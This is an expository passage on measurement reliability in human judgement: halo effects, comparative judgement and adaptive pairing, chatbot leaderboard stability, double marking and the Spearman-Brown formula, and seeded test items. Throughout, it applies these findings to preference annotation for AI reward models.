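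The students also rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent. Most who saw the warm interview found his appearance appealing, while most who saw the cold one found it irritating. The results for mannerisms were similar. About half the warm group liked his accent, but the overwhelming majority of the cold group did not.

He may actually have looked better in the warm interview, perhaps because he smiled more. To test this, Nisbett and Wilson showed both films without sound to another 34 students, who rated his appearance and mannerisms almost equally in the two versions. The silent films couldn't show whether his accent changed, and Nisbett and Wilson admit it may have been milder when he was being friendly. The result for appearance is therefore the most convincing of the three.

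The students did not notice this effect, and most denied, some heatedly, that their liking for the instructor had affected their other ratings. Those who had seen the cold version thought instead that his looks, mannerisms and accent had made them like him less. This matters for projects such as HelpSteer3-Preference that ask annotators to justify their choices, because an annotator who likes an answer's tone may sincerely write that it was more accurate.

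Nisbett and Wilson distinguish a weak form of halo from a strong one. In the weak form, people use a general impression to guess at something they have too little information to judge. In the strong form, the impression changes their judgement of something in plain view, such as the instructor's face. An annotator who rates the accuracy of a medical answer without looking anything up shows the weak form. Better information might be enough to correct that guess, but it would not have helped the Michigan students, who could already see what they were rating.

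Experiments on grading show that an impression of the student can affect marks even when the grader has the complete work to assess. Malouff, Stein and colleagues (2014), in *Preventing halo bias in grading the work of university students*, had 159 lecturers and teaching assistants grade the same piece of written work. Some had first graded a good talk by the student, some a poor talk by the same student, and some had seen no talk. Graders who had seen the good talk gave the written work higher marks than those who had seen the poor one, and those who had seen neither gave marks in between. The mark was for this piece of work alone, so the talk should not have affected it, even if a good talk is evidence of understanding and could help predict the student's next essay.

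Nisbett and Wilson describe an earlier experiment by Landy and Sigall in which male students judged an essay more favourably if they believed an attractive woman had written it. The effect was especially strong when the essay was poor.

*Bias in grading* (Malouff and Thorsteinsson, 2016) found that, across 20 experiments with 1,935 graders, irrelevant information about the student shifted marks by an average of 0.36 standard deviations. If marks are normally distributed, a grader who has heard something favourable will give a higher mark than one who has heard something unfavourable in about 60% of pairings, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The average includes prejudice about race and appearance as well as halo from earlier work, so it is only a rough guide to the size of the halo effect.

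### Confident answers and factual errors

An annotator has never met the author of a chatbot's answer, so any halo has to come mainly from the text. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this by having language models of the time write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowd workers checked each answer for ten kinds of error, such as factual mistakes, repetition and refusal to answer. A different group rated its overall quality from 1 to 5.

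Some answers were decoys that a model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rated the decoy below the other answer more than 97% of the time, so nearly all of them were paying attention. They were right to mark decoys down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in them, and neither fault depends on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators quickly decided an answer was bad and then expected to find errors in it. Some annotators may instead have used "incorrect" to mean "the wrong answer to this question", although the instructions told them to disregard the request when judging facts.

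In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions about tone: to write "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to be cautious and uncertain, to use complex language, or to use very simple language. To estimate the true error rates, the three researchers checked 300 answers for each type of error themselves.

The crowd workers missed factual errors that the researchers found, especially in assertive answers. In cautious answers, the crowd workers found more factual errors than in answers with no special instruction about tone, while the researchers found fewer. The crowd workers reported about as many factual errors in answers written in complex language as in others, although the researchers found fewer.

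This is good evidence that a confident tone hides errors, but the answers differed in more than tone, whereas Malouff's graders all marked the same work. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims. They also included many more refusals (24%, against 3.5% normally), which Hosking and colleagues left out of the main analysis. The conclusion therefore depends on the researchers' own error counts, which they accept are not strictly unbiased.

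A cleaner experiment would change only the tone of a finished answer, but this is difficult because adding doubt can also change what the answer claims. If a bridge opened in 1933, "the bridge opened in 1932" is false, but "the bridge may have opened around 1932" is arguably true. Layout is easier to isolate, because an editor can turn paragraphs into bullet points without changing a word. To test length, the editor could add sentences that are true but useless. Hosking and colleagues varied tone and vocabulary, so their results don't show how much length and layout affect judgements of accuracy.

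They also report that assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68. As with Thorndike's figures, the correlation has more than one possible explanation. Annotators may reward assertiveness, better answers may sound more assertive, or both may be true. If annotators do reward assertiveness, a reward model trained on their choices can learn to reward it too.

### What a single preference label hides

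Suppose answer A is confident and contains a false date, while answer B is hesitant and correct. Two annotators both prefer A. If they had scored accuracy and style separately, from 1 to 5, the scores might have been:

| | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B | Style of A | Style of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 2 | A |
| Annotator 2 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 | A |

Annotator 1 noticed the false date but decided that style mattered more. Annotator 2 trusted the confident answer and missed the error. A developer who collects only preferences gets the same label from both. Telling annotators to put accuracy first might change annotator 1's choice, but annotator 2 already believes that A is more accurate.

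The same ambiguity affects a finding by Hosking and colleagues about overall scores. They estimated how much each type of error lowered an answer's overall rating, and found that refusals lowered it most and factual errors much less. Annotators may not have cared much about factual errors, or may not have seen them. The estimate for factual errors may also be too low, because the crowd workers who labelled the errors agreed less about factual errors than about any other type, and unreliable labels tend to make an error look less important than it is.

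A developer can detect a halo in separate scores only by comparing them with something else, such as a fact-check or another annotator's scores. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish reanalysed OpenAI summaries that would allow such a comparison, because raters gave each summary four separate scores and many summaries had a second rater. They mention halo as a known problem but did not measure it.

Halo could matter there, because the Rasch model treats a rater's four scores for one summary as four separate pieces of evidence about its quality. Suppose the error in each score combines a shared impression, with a variance of 0.3, and independent error, with a variance of 0.7. Averaging the four scores reduces only the independent error, so the average has an error variance of 0.3 + 0.7/4, or 0.475. If all the error were independent, that variance would be 1/4, or 0.25. An analyst who ignored the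 halo would therefore think the average nearly twice as precise as it is.

### Keeping one judgement out of another

The oldest remedy is to judge one quality at a time. *Procedures in employment psychology* advised judges to rate everyone on the first ability before going on to the second. Marking every student's answer to one question before starting the next follows the same principle. The University of Zurich warns its examiners that when they mark student by student, a good first answer tends to earn a student extra points on later ones. English exam boards largely avoid this by splitting scripts into single questions, but an examiner who scores one essay on several criteria still sees the whole essay while scoring each one.

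There is some evidence that separating the scores makes them less alike. Saal and colleagues cite a 1949 study by Stockford and Bissell, in which the correlation between two traits varied with the distance between them on the rating form. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, roughly halved a measure of halo in model graders by requesting each score in a separate call. A model has no memory of the previous call, whereas a person who comes back to an answer may remember liking it. Critics of halo indices would also point out that less similar scores aren't necessarily more accurate. Scoring the five HelpSteer2 attributes in separate passes also requires annotators to read every answer five times.

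Developers could instead give each quality to a different annotator, so that nobody's score for style can affect their score for accuracy. But the annotator who judges accuracy still reads the confident prose. In Hosking's experiment, separate groups judged errors, overall quality and assertiveness, and the assertive tone still affected the error judgements. Using different annotators also reintroduces differences in severity. If the accuracy annotator is harsh and the style annotator is lenient, a model's style will seem better than its accuracy.

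Hiding the author's identity guards against impressions formed outside the text. Malouff and colleagues recommend it because the graders who had seen no talk gave marks that fell between those of the other two groups. Anonymous marking is easy in a written examination, but a supervisor can hardly mark a dissertation without knowing whose it is. Studies of anonymous marking in real courses have had mixed results, perhaps because many graders had no strong opinion of the student. Developers can also hide the model's name, which should stop a company's reputation from influencing annotators, but this doesn't change the model's tone or layout.

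Training may also reduce halo. *Mitigating the halo effect* describes how experienced music assessors watched recorded performances and noted what they had relied on for each of ten criteria. Their notes, including phrases that suggested halo, were used in new training and scoring guidance. Hosking and colleagues also think that precise instructions, examples and knowledgeable annotators would partly help. But Dennis's expert graders still showed halo, and *Halo Effects in Marketing Research* cites two studies with conflicting findings on whether people who know a subject better show less of it.

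These measures still expose the person who checks the facts to a persuasive style. To prevent this, a developer could have one person list an answer's factual claims in plain sentences and a second person check the list without seeing the answer. The experiments on tone suggest that this should help, though none of them tested it. It would add at least two steps to every label, and the person who writes the list could introduce errors. If "the drug may help some patients" goes onto the list as "the drug helps patients", the checker will mark a careful answer as false. An answer can also mislead by what it leaves out, even if every claim on the list is true, so someone still has to read the original after the facts have been checked.

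## Comparing two answers instead of marking each one

An annotator who records a preference label chooses between two answers and never has to decide what a 3 out of 5 means. Examination researchers call this method comparative judgement and have tested it as a replacement for marking. Judges pick the better of two scripts and move on to another pair. A statistical model then turns all the choices into a score for each script. Comparison removes differences in how severely judges mark, but most other causes of disagreement remain.

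### Thurstone's law of comparative judgement

Early psychologists used paired comparisons to study how people perceive physical properties such as loudness. In 1927 Louis Thurstone published a formula that extended the method to qualities with no physical measure, and he applied it to the excellence of handwriting and the seriousness of crimes.

Thurstone assumed that an object makes a slightly different impression each time someone judges it. Impressions of A scatter around a in a normal curve, and impressions of B scatter around b. The judge chooses whichever seems better at that moment. If both sets of impressions scatter independently with the same standard deviation, σ, then:

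P(A chosen over B) = Φ((a − b) / (σ√2))

Φ is the share of a normal curve below the value in brackets. With a gap of 1 and a σ of 1, judges choose A 76% of the time. A researcher can also use the formula in reverse to estimate the gap from how often judges choose A.

Thurstone described five versions of his law, and this one, Case 5, makes the most assumptions. Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, note that he recommended it only for "rather coarse scaling", though he seems to have used it more than the others. Developers use the Bradley-Terry model for preference labels. It replaces the normal curve with the logistic curve, which is easier to compute. When suitably scaled, the two curves never differ by more than about one percentage point.

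The assumption of equal scatter matters for reward models, which usually apply one curve to every kind of answer. Readers' impressions of a poem probably vary more than their impressions of an algebra solution. If seven in ten people prefer A, Thurstone's formula gives a gap of 0.74 when σ is 1 but 1.48 when σ is 2. A reward model that treats poems and algebra alike will underestimate the difference between two poems.

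### What cancels and what doesn't

Suppose a grader's impression of an answer is its quality, plus an adjustment s for the grader's severity, plus a personal reaction t to that particular answer. Whichever answer comes first also gets a bonus, p. If A comes first, the gap that the grader perceives is:

(a + s + t(A) + p) − (b + s + t(B)) = (a − b) + (t(A) − t(B)) + p

Comparing two answers cancels out a grader's severity if it applies equally to both. If A deserves 12 out of 20 and B deserves 11, a grader who is three marks too harsh thinks they are worth 9 and 8, and still chooses A. But a grader who is harsh only on long answers will favour the shorter one. A grader who cares more about style than the mark scheme does may give B two extra marks for elegance, and choose B by 13 to 12. A halo can also change the choice if it raises one answer more than the other, and the position bonus remains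 in full.

Edgeworth made the same point about whole lists of candidates in 1890, calling an examiner's constant harshness or generosity a "personal equation". According to Kimbell's *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (2021), Alastair Pollitt, a researcher at Cambridge Assessment, applied the argument to pairs of scripts in 2004.

Supporters of comparative judgement also cite the psychologist Donald Laming, who wrote that "all judgments are comparisons of one thing with another". On this view, an examiner who marks a single script is comparing it with scripts he remembers, which would help to explain contrast effects. Showing judges a second script at least gives them all the same one to compare against. But Kelly and colleagues point out that people who quote Laming usually leave out his next point, that such comparisons are "little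 better than ordinal". Laming thought people were better at comparing than at judging in isolation, but not good at either. He used his research to argue that examinations should stick to questions that examiners can mark objectively.

Thurstone also used materials that people can take in almost at once, whereas a judge has to read two long essays one after the other. Tom Bramley, also of Cambridge Assessment, suggested in 2007 that a judge who has to remember the first essay while reading the second may fall back on an internal standard, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary. Annotators who compare two long chatbot answers are in the same position.

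### Adaptive comparative judgement

Comparing scripts on paper is slow. In an early trial, six researchers sharing 20 portfolios kept having to wait for one that somebody else was reading. Software solved that problem. Kimbell describes the large trial that followed in 2009, part of the e-scape project at Goldsmiths, University of London. Its 28 judges, most of them teachers, compared 357 design and technology portfolios from 17 schools. They made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of the possible pairs, and Pollitt calculated a reliability of 0.95.

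Pollitt thought so few comparisons were enough because the software chose informative pairs. Comparing an excellent portfolio with a dreadful one is easy but adds little information, because the result is predictable. The information in a comparison is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the first portfolio wins, and it is greatest, at 0.25, when p is a half. The software paired portfolios at random in the first round, and then paired those with equal numbers of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament. From the fifth round it used the estimated scores to find pairs in which one portfolio was about twice as likely to win as the other. The information in such a comparison is about 0.22, nearly 90% of the maximum.

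This method is called adaptive comparative judgement. Pollitt (2012) promised "extremely reliable results" from it in *Comparative judgement for assessment*. Marking essays with a mark scheme rarely gives a reliability near 0.95.

### How coin tosses can look reliable

Bramley simulated the procedure in 2015 and found that choosing pairs adaptively could inflate the reliability coefficient. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, report coefficients above 0.8 even from random data, where the true reliability is zero.

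The coefficient is called scale separation reliability. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) gives the formula:

reliability = (variance of estimated scores − average squared standard error) / variance of estimated scores

The standard error is the model's estimate of how far chance might have moved a score. In the e-scape trial, the standard deviation of the scores was 4.45 times the typical standard error, so the reliability was 1 − 1/4.45², or 0.95.

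Suppose judges toss a coin for every pair and each script takes part in 20 comparisons. If the pairs are chosen at random, luck alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 0.45. The standard error is also about 0.45, so the formula correctly gives a reliability of about zero.

Adaptive pairing changes which opponents a script faces. A script's score is roughly the average score of its opponents plus the logarithm of its wins divided by its losses. A script with 12 wins and 8 losses gets about 0.4 from its record, which is also its total against random opponents, whose average score is zero. But if the script wins its early comparisons by luck, adaptive software pairs it with others that have also been lucky. If their average score is 0.8, its total is about 1.2. Its higher score then helps to raise the scores of the scripts that beat it, and the reverse happens among the unlucky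 scripts at the bottom. The scores spread out, but their standard errors hardly change because the number of comparisons is the same. If the standard deviation of the scores rises to 1.1, the formula gives (1.21 − 0.20) / 1.21, or 0.83.

Pollitt objected that Bramley's simulations were unrealistic, so Bramley and Vitello collected real judgements of 150 GCSE English essays. Eighteen examiners compared adaptively chosen pairs, and 16 others compared random pairs. Each group made about 14 judgements per essay. The reported reliability was 0.97 for the adaptive pairs and 0.72 for the random ones. Yet the scores from random pairs predicted the candidates' results in other English assessments slightly better, which would be odd if those scores were really so much less reliable.

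Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, reanalysed these data and showed how far the adaptive scale had stretched. Their combined figures are the best guide to the real spread because they include both sets of judgements and some extra comparisons among 20 of the essays.

| Standard deviation of essay scores | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All data combined |
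|---|---|---|---|
| As originally reported | 4.65 | 1.77 | 1.52 |
| With a correction common in the field | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
| With imaginary extra results for every pair | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |

The common correction makes scores less extreme for essays that have won or lost nearly all their comparisons. It does little here because adaptive pairing gives most essays a more even record. The alternative in the last row gives every essay a tiny fraction of a win and a loss against every other essay. A very high score would make even a fraction of a loss to a weak essay extremely improbable, so the model moves the two scores closer together. Hamilton and Tawn conclude that better estimation could make adaptive pairing usable, and regret that worries about the coefficient have put people off an efficient method. But the correction strength that best suited the adaptive data was too high for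 the random data.

A simpler check is to have two teams judge the same work and correlate their scores. If the teams decided by tossing coins, they would favour different scripts and the correlation would be about zero. Kimbell reports that two studies of mathematics passed this test, with correlations of 0.86 and 0.87 between teams and a reported reliability of about 0.9. A study of International Baccalaureate essays failed it, because the two teams' scores correlated at only 0.64 despite a reported reliability of 0.95.

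The software's developers accepted the criticism and made the pairing less adaptive. They recommended choosing scripts at least 1.5 points apart on the model's scale and running at least 15 rounds before trusting the coefficient. A comparison at that distance gives about 60% of the maximum information by Pollitt's formula, so this spacing removes much of the advantage of choosing close pairs. Bramley thought the change sensible but asked whether adaptive pairing was worthwhile when random pairing is safe and only somewhat slower.

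### Comparisons rebuilt from marks

Even with random pairs, comparative judgement gathers many opinions about each script, whereas ordinary marking usually gathers one. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, separated the effect of comparing from the effect of having more opinions. Seventeen other examiners had already marked the same 150 essays in the ordinary way. For each pair in the random study, Benton and Gallacher took the marks one of these examiners had given and counted the essay with the higher mark as that examiner's choice. If the marks were equal, they chose an essay at random.

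The scores from these artificial comparisons predicted candidates' other English results about as well as the scores from real comparisons, so seeing two essays side by side doesn't seem to have improved the examiners' judgement. Comparative judgement predicted those results better than one examiner's raw mark, but almost half of that advantage disappeared when Benton and Gallacher adjusted each examiner's marks for severity and spread. The rest presumably came from having more examiners.

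Comparing essays also wasn't quicker overall. A comparison took 3.5 minutes, against an estimated 7 minutes to mark one essay, but each essay needed about 13 comparisons. The total time per essay was about the same as marking it three times, but the predictions were only as good as those from marking it twice. The marking time is a rough estimate from a questionnaire, and the study covers a single essay task, so the result could differ elsewhere.

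This result is discouraging for preference labels, because comparative judgement worked by collecting many judgements of each piece of work, and most preference datasets don't have that many. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* provisionally advises 41 comparisons for each piece. In a dataset such as HelpSteer3-Preference, a chatbot answer is compared with one other answer, and the pair gets a few labels. A reward model partly makes up for this by learning from thousands of similar answers, but it can't average away a preference that most annotators share, such as a liking for confident prose.

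Overlap between judges also helps examination researchers find those who judge differently. In *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, Walland and Benton (2026) had 15 examiners make 100 comparisons each and dropped one whose choices fitted badly with the others'. The fit statistic can't show whether such a judge is careless or has different priorities.

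### When ratings and comparisons conflict

The ratings and choices of Dsouza and Kovatchev's students matched only 60% of the time, which suggests that rating and comparing don't capture the same opinion. If they did, an annotator who rates answer A above answer B should also choose A.

*Peering Through Preferences* (2023) looked for reasons why marks and comparisons conflicted in annotators' written explanations for a subset of 50 instructions, each with two answers. In one conflicting case, the annotators who compared the answers preferred one because it was dense with information and found the other dull. In another, they called the answer they rejected "a bit unnatural" compared with the one they preferred. Annotators tended to write longer explanations when comparing answers and to focus on the differences between them. For short questions with one right and one wrong answer, marks and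 comparisons agreed, and so did the explanations.

The paper concludes that the format changes what annotators care about. That is plausible, since an answer may not seem dull until a livelier one appears next to it. But if different people did the rating and the comparing, some of these conflicts are ordinary disagreements between people.

When ratings and comparisons conflict, it isn't obvious which a developer should trust. Users normally see one answer at a time, which is a reason to trust ratings if the aim is to please users. But a comparison may help an annotator notice an omission they would miss when reading one answer alone, and in that case the comparison is the better guide.

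### What a comparison discards

Suppose annotators could give perfect marks out of 5 to three pairs of answers:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Preference label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 5 | 4 | A |
| Pair 2 | 2 | 1 | A |
| Pair 3 | 5 | 1 | A |

The label is the same for every pair, so it doesn't show that both answers in pair 2 are bad, or that the gap in pair 3 is four times as large as in the other pairs. An annotator who has to choose between two dangerous pieces of medical advice will produce a label that rewards one of them.

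Pollitt (2004), in *Let's stop marking exams*, says that an examination must put candidates in order and usually also attach constant standards to that order. Comparisons alone only put candidates in order, which is a serious limitation for examinations. If every candidate in one year is weak, the best still comes top. To keep standards constant, an exam board could mix in scripts from an earlier year whose grades it already knows. A developer could similarly include reference answers that experts have judged acceptable. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators can instead say that neither answer is valid, and can indicate how strongly they prefer one.

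With enough votes, the Bradley-Terry model can estimate the gap between two answers from how often people choose each one, but that gap measures how much people agree, not how much the difference matters. If two answers are identical except for a spelling mistake in one, nearly everyone will choose the other. If nineteen in twenty do, the model estimates a gap of 2.9. A much more important difference, such as between two approaches to a moral dilemma, might split people 60 to 40 and produce a gap of only 0.4.

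### Leaderboards built on votes

Public leaderboards have a version of Bramley's problem. On LM Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) describes the site as using active sampling to select pairs of models, then ranking the models by Bradley-Terry score. Earlier votes can therefore affect which models are paired next, as in adaptive comparative judgement.

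The inflation is probably much smaller for models ranked by votes. Each essay in Bramley and Vitello's study had about 14 comparisons, which gives a standard error of at least 0.53. A model with 5,000 votes against close rivals has a standard error of about 0.03, so luck can't change its score much. Inflation also builds up when scripts that won by luck are compared with each other. A new model with a few lucky wins would mostly be compared with established models whose scores are based on thousands of votes, and it would soon start losing to them. The risk is greater if many new models are added together and mostly compared with each other.

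These arguments are based on how the mechanism works, and the size of any inflation on LM Arena is an open question. The site could settle it by repeating Bramley's test, which would mean replacing every vote with a coin toss, letting the software choose pairs as usual, and checking whether the scores spread out more than expected from their standard errors.

Recent analyses have found other reasons to distrust small differences in rank. *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) recalculated the uncertainty in models' ranks from a public set of about 140,000 Arena comparisons, using a stricter standard that limits the chance of any error across the whole table. This matters when a table contains many comparisons, because if each of 50 independent comparisons has a 5% chance of error, the chance of at least one error is 92%. The stricter intervals were the same as Arena's for about half the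 models and wider for the rest.

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) finds the votes that most affect a ranking, removes them and recalculates to confirm that the order changes. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026) also adds and reverses votes. Across seven datasets, changing fewer than 1% of comparisons was enough to substantially affect the top models, the full ranking and the certainty of the scores.

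That sounds worse than it is, because these methods search for the most influential votes. Suppose model A beats model B in 2,520 of 5,000 votes. Removing 41 of A's wins, or 0.8% of the votes, puts B ahead, but removing 41 votes at random would very rarely do so. A's lead was also unconvincing to begin with, since two equal models could easily produce a 50.4% share by chance.

Random carelessness by voters therefore threatens the ranking less than the 1% figure suggests. Deliberate manipulation is a bigger threat, because someone who wants to promote a model can choose which comparisons to vote on. Using the same perturbation framework, they could promote or demote particular models with fewer votes than earlier manipulation methods needed.

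## Double marking and the number of graders needed

Part of the reliability of comparative judgement comes from the number of examiners who see each script. Exam boards can get a similar benefit from ordinary marking by having more than one examiner mark the same work. In blind double marking, two examiners mark a script without seeing each other's marks. In non-blind double marking, the second examiner sees the first's mark and often the comments as well.

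The board then has to turn two marks into one. It can average them, ask the two examiners to agree on a mark, or use adjudication, in which a third examiner, often a senior one, decides. Adjudication is expensive, so a board may use it only when the first two marks are far apart.

Averaging examiners' marks and having a senior examiner decide the mark reflect different ideas of a correct mark. Brooks (2004) explains in *Double Marking Revisited* that English exam boards consider a more senior examiner's mark closer to the true one. Supporters of averaging share Edgeworth's view that the true mark is the average of what all competent examiners would give.

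### The Spearman-Brown formula

If graders' errors are independent, the reliability of one grader's marks is enough to predict the reliability of an average of several graders' marks. Let T be the variance from real differences between scripts, and E the variance of one grader's errors.

1. One grader's reliability is r = T / (T + E).
2. Averaging the marks of k graders leaves T unchanged but divides the error variance by k, because independent errors partly cancel. The reliability of the average is therefore T / (T + E/k).
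3. If one grader's marks have a total variance of 1, then T = r and E = 1 − r. Substituting these and multiplying top and bottom by k gives:

reliability of the average = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Charles Spearman and William Brown each published this formula in 1910. The table applies it to a fairly unreliable grader and a very reliable one.

| Number of graders | One grader's reliability is 0.5 | One grader's reliability is 0.9 |
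|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

In the first column of results, the second grader adds 0.17 and the third adds 0.08. The fourth and fifth together add only another 0.08.

The formula worked well in a large American examination. In December 1963, about 80,000 applicants to American colleges wrote a 20-minute essay, which 145 readers marked within a week. Coffman, McConville and Myers (1964), in *Reliability of Reading of the College Board English Composition Test, December 1963*, estimated from 125 papers that one reading had an average reliability of 0.41 and the sum of two readings 0.577, close to the 0.58 that the formula predicts. The reliability of one reading fell to 0.26 on the last day, probably because readers relaxed as the end approached. At that level, the board would have needed four readings to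 match the reliability of two average ones.

### Experiments with several markers

In 1949 Wiseman argued for multiple marking, using compositions from the 11-plus, an examination that English children took before secondary school. Four teachers marked each composition by general impression, and he added up their marks. He chose teachers whose own marking was consistent but did not expect them to agree with one another, because he wanted each composition "illuminated by beams from different angles". He reported reliabilities of up to 0.946 and argued that three or four quick readings take no longer than one detailed marking.

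Brooks describes a 1966 test of the same idea with older pupils, in which Britton, Martin and Rosen had four people mark each of 500 English essays by 16-year-olds. Three marked by general impression and one for mechanical accuracy. The combined mark was significantly more reliable than the board's official single mark, even though the board had briefed its examiners carefully.

Cox objected in 1967 that adding markers was "merely a device for getting the same mark every time". Pilliner showed in 1969 that this is true only if each marker is very consistent but the markers hardly agree with one another. Suppose one marker's marks have a variance of 100, of which 10 comes from the quality of the essays, 80 from the marker's lasting opinions and 10 from momentary error. Averaging four such markers leaves 10 for quality, 20 for opinions and 2.5 for momentary error. If the same four mark the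 essays again, their two averages will correlate at 30/32.5, or 0.92. If four new markers mark them instead, the two teams' averages will correlate at only 10/32.5, or 0.31. It therefore matters which correlation a researcher reports. Lucas later questioned whether Wiseman's 0.946 measured agreement between markers or only each team's consistency with itself.

Pilliner also showed that if markers agree reasonably well, reliability rises with the size of the team. Lucas measured the gains in 1971 by having six examiners mark the same 44 biology essays during live marking in South Australia. Adding a second marker improved reliability the most, and adding a third and a fourth gave smaller but statistically significant gains.

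Wood and Quinn found in 1976 that when two examiners mark each essay, it hardly matters how they are paired. Ten examiners marked 100 English essays, and the researchers could compare 45 pairs. Even the least consistent pair was more consistent than the best single examiner, and deliberately matched pairs did little better than random ones. But two markers can leave large errors, as Hartog and Rhodes's pairs of examiners did.

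In an early study by Head, four biology teachers marked 290 scripts, and their marks correlated at 0.64 on average. When Head averaged the marks in pairs, the correlation rose to 0.84, higher than the 0.78 the formula predicts. Head may have compared pairs that had a teacher in common, such as A and B with A and C. Teacher A's errors would then have appeared in both averages and raised the correlation.

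Later studies found much smaller gains. Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) describes a 2005 experiment by Fearnley with 100 scripts in English and business studies. The average of two marks was slightly closer to a senior examiner's mark than a single mark was. But random pairing significantly improved agreement for at most a quarter of the examiners, and made it worse for one. Black then used 512,224 marks that examiners in six subjects had given to seeds, the pre-marked answers that boards hide among live ones. Double marking again brought only small improvements, which would hardly have changed how often candidates received the right grade.

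The second column of results in the table suggests one reason, which is that a second examiner can remove little error where examiners are already reliable. Both studies also compared examiners with senior examiners, but averaging brings a mark closer to the average of ordinary examiners. If ordinary examiners are all a little more generous than the senior one, their average will also be more generous.

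Averaging two marks can reduce reliability when one examiner is much less accurate than the other. Suppose examiner A's errors have a variance of 4 and examiner B's have a variance of 16. The error variance of their average is (4 + 16)/4, or 5, so the board would do better to use A's mark alone. Cresswell showed in 1983 that simply adding two marks rarely gives the most reliable result, and proposed weighting them. A weight of 80% for A and 20% for B would reduce the error variance to 3.2, but to choose those weights the board would have to know how accurate each examiner is.

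Ofqual doubted that the benefit of universal double marking would justify its cost. Exam boards handled about 16 million scripts in summer 2012, and marking each one twice would have required twice as many examiners from a pool that was already too small.

### When the second examiner can see the first mark

Graders appear to disagree less when the second can see the first's mark. Researchers at Cambridge Assessment demonstrated this with 200 GCSE scripts in English and 200 in Classical Greek, first marked in June 2004. Assistant examiners re-marked all the scripts blind. Senior or experienced examiners re-marked half of their scripts blind and half with the original marks and comments visible. A principal examiner adjudicated when the new mark differed from the original by more than 10% of the marks available.

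| Second marking | English (out of 40): average gap | English: scripts needing adjudication | Greek (out of 60): average gap | Greek: scripts needing adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, by assistants | 4.5 marks | 38% | 2.2 marks | 5.5% |
| Blind, by senior examiners | 5.6 marks | 51.5% | 2.0 marks | 2.5% |
| First mark visible, by senior examiners | 1.8 marks | 11.5% | 0.7 marks | 0% |

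In English, the senior examiners averaged 3.2 marks above the original average when they marked blind, but only 0.7 above it when they could see the first mark. Seeing the original marks seems to have drawn them away from their own standard. The comments may also have helped them notice real strengths and faults they would have missed when marking blind, so the extra agreement may not all have been imitation. The experiment lacked the full standardisation meeting that precedes live marking, which may have made the blind gaps larger than usual.

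Whatever the reason, the second mark was no longer independent, so the Spearman-Brown formula doesn't apply. Suppose each examiner's reliability is 0.5. If their errors are independent, averaging two marks raises reliability to 0.67. If the second examiner follows the first so closely that their errors correlate at 0.8, averaging removes only a tenth of the error variance and reliability rises to 0.53, so the board would gain little from paying for the second marking.

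Visible comments also did not make marking faster. Examiners marked five or six scripts an hour with or without them, so the only saving came from fewer adjudications. AI developers face the same problem if a reviewer checks an annotator's choice with that choice on the screen. Showing the reviewer an unlabelled copy would give a more independent second opinion for about the same effort.

### Errors that more graders cannot remove

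Graders who don't see each other's scores can still make the same mistake. Suppose annotators score chatbot answers for accuracy, and each annotator's scores have a variance of 100. Real differences in accuracy account for 40, a shared liking for confident prose accounts for 20, and individual errors account for the other 40. Any two annotators' scores correlate at 0.6, because both accuracy and the shared liking make them agree. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of ten annotators' scores a reliability of 0.94.

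But the variance of that average is 40 + 20 + 4, or 64, and accuracy accounts for only 40 of that, or 63%. Adding annotators reduces only the 4, so even an unlimited number would raise the share to just 67%.

### Seeds and test items

Double marking shows when two examiners disagree, but not which of them is wrong. Seeding compares each examiner's mark with the definitive mark that senior examiners have already set. A candidate whose answer is used as a seed keeps the definitive mark, whatever marks other examiners give the answer. Song, LeBeau and Lee (2021), in *Rater Effects and Double Scoring in IRT Proficiency Estimation*, describe a similar check called validity scoring, as well as back scoring, in which experienced raters verify other raters' scores. If the experienced raters can see those scores, back scoring has the same weakness as non-blind double marking.

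At the usual rate, an examiner who marks 200 answers marks about ten seeds. Suppose a good examiner falls outside the tolerance on 5% of answers and a careless one on 25%. If the board stops anyone who misses two or more seeds, it will stop 76% of careless examiners and 9% of good ones. Stopping anyone who misses even one seed would catch 94% of careless examiners, but also 40% of good ones.

The choice of seeds affects what they can detect. Rhead and colleagues point out that a long question may show perfect agreement because all its seeds were blank answers. Seeds also work only if examiners mark them as they mark everything else. Brooks describes an experiment by Braun in which readers received photocopied essays among the originals, and some admitted treating the photocopies differently. Even well-chosen, well-hidden seeds can't reveal a chance error on any of the other 190 answers.

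The counterpart in annotation is a test item with a known answer, such as a pair in which one chatbot answer is about the wrong subject. An annotator who chooses that answer is probably not reading, or may be a program. Such items need an answer that nobody would dispute, so they tend to be easy. Hosking's annotators nearly always marked down the decoys but missed factual errors in assertive answers. If a test used a harder pair, on which honest annotators split 60 to 40, it would fail four in ten of them.

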